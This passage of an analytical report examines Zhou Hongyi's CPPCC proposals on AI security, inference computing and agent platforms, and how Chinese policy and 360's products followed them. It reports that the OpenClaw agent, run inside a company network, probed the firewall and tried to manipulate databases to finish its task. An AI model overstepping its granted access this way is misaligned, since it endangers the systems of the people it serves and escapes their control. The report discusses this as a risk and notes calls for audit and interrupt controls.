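To put this into practice, Zhou asked government departments to issue policies encouraging leading firms with complete "security + AI" products. These firms would develop protection for all three layers, using security models, and bring it to market faster. He also asked for these firms to head an alliance of suppliers, customers and research institutes, whose members would share results and test products before selling them more widely.

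360 closely fits the description of a lead firm. In his China Daily article, published on 6 March, Zhou wrote that 360 had already introduced "model-driven security" for large models and formed a large-model security alliance with industry partners, research institutions and users. He was therefore asking the state to encourage products that 360 already sold and a type of alliance it had already set up. Other firms could have qualified too. Qi Xiangdong of Qi-Anxin also made a proposal on AI security that year, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025).

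An alliance could be useful, because customers see failures that developers miss, and a small security firm may not have a large AI system to test its product on. But Zhou's plan would let the leading sellers run the body that tests their own products, and the published accounts mention no independent evaluator. Competitors outside the alliance could find it harder to win customers.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the safety framework

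On 28 October 2025 the NPC's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added its first article on AI, effective 1 January 2026. Caixin Global (2025) described the change as part of a shift away from a comprehensive AI law, which had stalled. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendments also strengthen ethical oversight and risk monitoring, according to CADE Project's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*.

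The clause on cybersecurity is the closest match to Zhou's proposal. It favours the kind of product that 360 sells, but it covers using AI to defend any network, while Zhou mainly wanted to defend AI systems. It also doesn't create an alliance or provide special support for lead firms. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that the NPC attributed the article to requests from some standing committee members, local governments and members of the public. It credits neither Zhou nor the CPPCC.

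The higher fines in the same amendment may increase 360's sales more. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum fine for failing to protect their networks rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million in the most serious cases. For other network operators, it rose from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million. The increases give organisations a stronger reason to pay for security, whether or not they use AI.

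TC260, the standards committee behind the 2024 security requirements, also released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework is guidance rather than law. Its first version, from September 2024, listed hallucination as a risk, so the committee knew about the problem before Zhou's proposal.

### The commended proposal on data

In January 2026 the CPPCC National Committee announced its 100 outstanding proposals of 2025. Sina Tech reported that they included a different proposal by Zhou, on the security of data circulation (the exchange of data between organisations). The text of the committee's English notice does not mention him.

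His award was for a proposal about data, a subject that overlaps with AI when organisations exchange data to train models or fill knowledge bases. The award does not show that officials accepted his requests on hallucinations or the security of large models.

Government policy on data circulation was also well advanced before the 2025 session. An official plan from that January, *关于完善数据流通安全治理 更好促进数据要素市场化价值化的实施方案* (2025), aimed to have a system of security rules largely in place by the end of 2027. It called for wider use of data-security technology and support for the industry that supplies it. Zhou's proposal came too late to prompt the plan, but it may have helped officials carry it out or refine it.

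## 2026: inference computing, agent platforms and security agents

Zhou's 2026 proposals were mostly about AI agents. He asked for computing power to run them, public platforms to help small firms build them, and support for companies that make agents to defend networks. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026), published on the CPPCC's website, presents these requests as parts of a "six forces model" of the AI industry.

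### The six forces

The forces are electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity. Electricity powers the computers that run agents, and the agents turn a model's general abilities into skill at a particular job. People who understand both AI and the business direct the agents, and security products protect the agents. The result is steady productivity.

The model is a reasonable checklist. A factory with cheap computing gains little from an agent if nobody can explain to the agent how the factory works. But the published accounts do not rank the forces or estimate how much of each China lacks, so the model doesn't show where the state should spend first. It also emphasizes what 360 sells. In October 2026 Zhou told Liu Xiangming of the business outlet TMTPost that 360 would not compete in base models and would concentrate on agent platforms and AI security.

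### Computing for inference

To train a model, developers run enormous amounts of data through it and adjust its parameters, which can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. Inference means running the finished model each time someone uses it. Developers can train a model wherever electricity is cheap because nobody is waiting for an answer, whereas a person or a machine is usually waiting during inference.

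Agents need far more inference than chatbots do. A chatbot runs the model to write one reply. An agent makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, and each step runs the model again, often on a longer text. Zhou said in June that an open-ended agent might use more than 10 million tokens, or even more than 100 million, on a single goal, as Wang reported in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

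Demand has grown accordingly. The world's inference computing grew more than 100-fold in 2025, according to a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Guiyang Daily reported that China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, over 1,000 times the level two years earlier.

Zhou wanted the government to plan for this demand through "national coordination + regional refinement", according to Lv and Zhu in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*. The government would build dense, low-latency (fast-responding) clusters in major industrial areas and shift computing between regions as demand changed.

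Coordination could reduce waste, because regions had built their own centres with different standards and little connection between them. An executive at the computing company Sugon's Henan subsidiary told Guiyang Daily that scheduling work across centres had raised use of the network's capacity from under 50% to full load, though this figure comes from a supplier. Such scheduling is difficult. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that operators have to match many kinds of work to suitable chips and storage, and allow for how far the data is from the computers.

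The case for building clusters near factories is narrower. A signal in optical fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to reach a data centre 2,000 km away and return. An agent that called its model 50 times in a row would lose about a second. That hardly matters for a report that takes several minutes, but it could matter a great deal for controlling a robot on a production line. For less urgent work, cheap electricity may matter more than being nearby. Chongqing's computing plan, issued in June, includes a cluster of at least 10,000 chips and a low-cost "token factory", apparently at a base in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest.

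### Domestic chips for inference

Zhou also asked the state to encourage Chinese chips designed for inference. In the October interview with TMTPost, he recommended using American chips for training as a stopgap and Chinese ones for inference.

Starting with inference makes technical sense because one chip or a small group can often handle a request, whereas training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly and reliably for weeks. A Chinese chip that is not good enough for training may therefore still be useful for inference, and the inference market is growing fast.

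But Chinese companies cannot count on getting American chips, because the United States has tightened its export controls since 2022. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to RMB 79.2 billion, which was below its target. Tencent's president, Liu Chiping, blamed a shortage of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, and said none had been available to buy for a long time, according to China Securities Journal.

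Better inference chips also can't make up for a weak model. In June, Zhou put the gap in basic ability between Chinese and American models at 20% to 30%, and it could widen if China neglected training hardware. Training and inference overlap, since developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks many times and rewarding success, and the attempts are inference. Domestic inference chips could do some of that work, but China would still need training chips for the rest.

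Zhou's advice is therefore sensible as an order of priorities for the next few years, but risky as a long-term policy. 360 gives up little by following it, because the company has chosen not to compete in the base models that need the most training. 360 can also build on other companies' work in inference. In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software framework it uses to run its models, and Zhou said this reflected the importance of technological sovereignty, according to Sina's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026).

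### Agent platforms and training

Zhou said that technical difficulty, weak security and a shortage of people who knew both AI and their own industry were holding back adoption. He suggested that government departments take the lead in building public platforms for agents. The platforms would combine models with industry tools and help small and medium-sized firms develop agents from start to finish at low cost.

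A small firm that cannot afford AI engineers could benefit from this. 360 sells its own agent platform, Nano Work, so a free public service could compete with it, but a government contract to supply that service would bring 360 business. The published accounts do not name a supplier or a budget.

The proposal paired the platforms with training, and in later interviews Zhou explained why he thought business staff should have a large part in it. He told Wang that an agent could not do a company's work until the company had turned its employees' unwritten knowledge into skills the agent could use. For example, an experienced clerk may know which customers' orders need a second check and what to do when a delivery goes wrong. In October he recommended training all employees first, then giving them personal AI tools without rushing to connect these to core production systems. After three to six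 months, the company could start building agents for its workflows.

The main limit of a public platform is that it can supply models and tools but not a firm's own knowledge. Wang noted that the quality of a company's data and records affects whether agents can do real work for it. Many small firms have poor records, so they may need more help improving them than with the technology.

### Agents for network defence

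Zhou's security proposal addressed the threat of "hacker agents", which attack faster than people can respond. He asked the state to support companies with both security and AI expertise in developing security agents. These would find software vulnerabilities, check that they are real and get them fixed. They would also trace attacks, using a network's records to work out how an intruder got in and where the attack came from. He wanted the agents deployed in critical infrastructure and on the industrial internet, which connects factory equipment.

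Zhou again applied his slogan of "using models to govern models", but now specified the jobs and the customers. As in 2025, the companies he wanted the state to support closely resembled 360. Operators of critical infrastructure are attractive customers, especially since the amended Cybersecurity Law's higher fines took effect in January 2026.

Other CPPCC members made overlapping requests. Qi Xiangdong of Qi-Anxin called for upgrading cybersecurity as AI spread, according to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026). Lv and Zhu reported that Guo Yufeng, deputy general manager of the chipmaker Phytium, wanted China to both improve security and add AI when it replaced foreign industrial control systems.

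### 360's answer to Mythos

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software. According to Li's *让Agent挖漏洞* (2026), Anthropic shared it with Glasswing, an alliance that left out Chinese companies. On 24 June Zhou unveiled Tulongfeng, an agent system for finding flaws, and called it "China's version of Mythos". He warned of "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan Chinese systems for flaws and Chinese companies had nothing comparable, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

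360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may be real flaws that regulators had not reviewed, since 360 says the system tests each one before counting it, but the larger number depends on 360's own testing. 360's press release describes "several" of Tulongfeng's finds as high-risk, while CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes all 105 that way. TMTPost reported that the total had passed 10,000 by October but gave no new figure for confirmed flaws.

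The accounts of how Tulongfeng compares with Mythos are harder to square:

| Account | Comparison with Mythos |
|---|---|
| 360's press release, 24 June | Equal capability |
| AsiaOne, 25 June | "Mythos-equivalent", though Chinese base models trail by 20–30% |
| CBINews, 26 June | Equal, and ahead in some respects, with the same gap in base models |
| Li, 8 July | Equal because it can find the three main types of flaw |

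Zhou explained the apparent contradiction by saying that 360 had combined a weaker model with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. A good system like this can improve a model's performance, and Li described an 80-point model performing at 90. But Anthropic's customers can build tools around Mythos too, so this method does not by itself close the gap.

Two systems can also find the same types of flaw but differ in how many they find and how difficult those flaws are. By May, according to Li, Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. 360's total of 3,432 is not broken down by severity. The figures come from different software, and none of these accounts describes a test of both systems on the same code. Tulongfeng has had some success, including finding flaws in Windows, Office and Excel that Zhou said Microsoft had acknowledged, but 360 has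 not shown that the system matches Mythos.

At the launch, Zhou also announced Yitianzhen, an automated defence system, and an alliance to check Chinese software and hardware for flaws. Two weeks later, Li said Yitianzhen had yet to go live. The alliance had 20 domestic suppliers, according to Wang, and its first members included the operating-system developer Kylin, the chipmaker Biren and Guo's company, Phytium. Alliance members and operators of critical infrastructure would be the first to use 360's new tools. Zhou was therefore offering security agents to these operators less than four months after asking the state to support such agents for critical infrastructure. He had similarly followed his 2023 proposal with the Zhipu partnership.

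### Which agents companies should use

A week after the proposals, Zhou was enthusiastic about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take over a user's computer and that many Chinese people call "the lobster". At a press event on 12 March he said it would quickly popularise agents in China, according to Sina's *周鸿祎:OpenClaw将推动智能体概念普及* (2026). In June he told Wang that putting open-ended agents on a company's internal network was highly dangerous, because nobody could predict which tools they would use or what they would do with them. 360 had decided not to connect OpenClaw to Nano Work, partly because of this danger and partly because of token costs.

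By October he was saying that OpenClaw was worse than a virus when used inside a company. He told TMTPost that on an internal network it had, for example, probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases, perhaps only to finish the task it had been given.

These positions are compatible if companies instead adopt the workflow agents Zhou recommends, which use only the tools and permissions a company has approved and follow its existing procedures. An invoice agent, for example, could read bills and prepare payments but could not send money or access the firewall. Such an agent is less flexible, but its mistakes do less damage and are easier to trace. The published accounts of the March proposals do not distinguish workflow agents from other kinds, and a public platform that helped thousands of inexperienced firms build agents would need to enforce that distinction.

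His security products are harder to reconcile with the warning. 360 says Yitianzhen can plan its own tasks on a live network, judge alerts and respond to them, and Zhou wants defence to move towards "autopilot". Yitianzhen therefore needs the broad access and freedom to act that made OpenClaw dangerous. Fixed limits on its actions would reduce the risk. According to Yicai, Zhou called in September for controls that let people audit, interrupt and block agents. But waiting for human approval would lose some of the speed that justified using an agent.

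### The Work Report and the five-year plan

As in 2024, officials had drafted the 2026 Government Work Report before they could process that session's proposals. In it, the government already promised "faster application of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents". The report also covered national coordination of computing power, very large computing clusters and closer planning of computing and electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026). The draft 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, submitted to the same session, also listed agents among the technologies to advance.

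These documents therefore already contained much of Zhou's framework, including electricity, computing and agents. Xinhua's summary does not include his more specific requests, which were for inference clusters near industry, inference chips, public agent platforms and security agents.

The government had been planning coordinated computing since at least 2023, when it issued opinions on building a nationwide computing network. The *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for connecting computing centres, set a goal of national, regional and industry platforms by 2026. Zhou's "national coordination + regional refinement" closely resembles this arrangement, except that he wanted it designed around inference.

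### Policy since March

Officials have continued to build the network. In April Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, described a structure of national hubs, regional centres and "edge" sites close to users, and a programme to make computing affordable for small firms, according to China Electronics News. In May the national data regulator promised to speed up the network's development (Cheng, 2026, *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network*).

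The edge sites come close to the clusters near industry that Zhou requested. Gao Wen, an NPC deputy who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, also told Economic Daily during the session that China should train models in large centres with cheap electricity and build small ones where users need quick responses. Gao's laboratory works on the computing network, so he is at least as likely as Zhou to be the source of the idea.

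Policy on agents moved quickly too. On 8 May the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued China's first guidelines specifically for agents. According to the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, the guidelines set priorities for 19 areas of use, including energy, healthcare, courts and banking. They aim to make agents easier to develop and use, as Zhou wanted, but a commentary published on Huanqiu mentions shared standards and an open ecosystem rather than a public platform. On security, the commentary describes product rules and risk prevention for agents in general, while Zhou had asked the government to support agents that defend networks.

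Zhou's proposals are unlikely to have prompted the guidelines. The regulators presented the guidelines as a way to carry out the State Council's AI Plus policy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The CPPCC also did not hold its meeting on handling the year's proposals until 30 March, which left three agencies less than six weeks to draft and agree on the document. At most, his requests may have reinforced work already under way.

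360 can also shape thinking about agents more directly. In June, it and CAICT published *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), a report on building, testing and managing agents for companies. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, one of the three agencies behind the May guidelines. The report came out too late to have influenced the guidelines, but it may affect how companies and officials apply them.

No ministry's reply to Zhou's 2026 proposals appears to be public, and a commendation for one of them would probably not come before early 2027.
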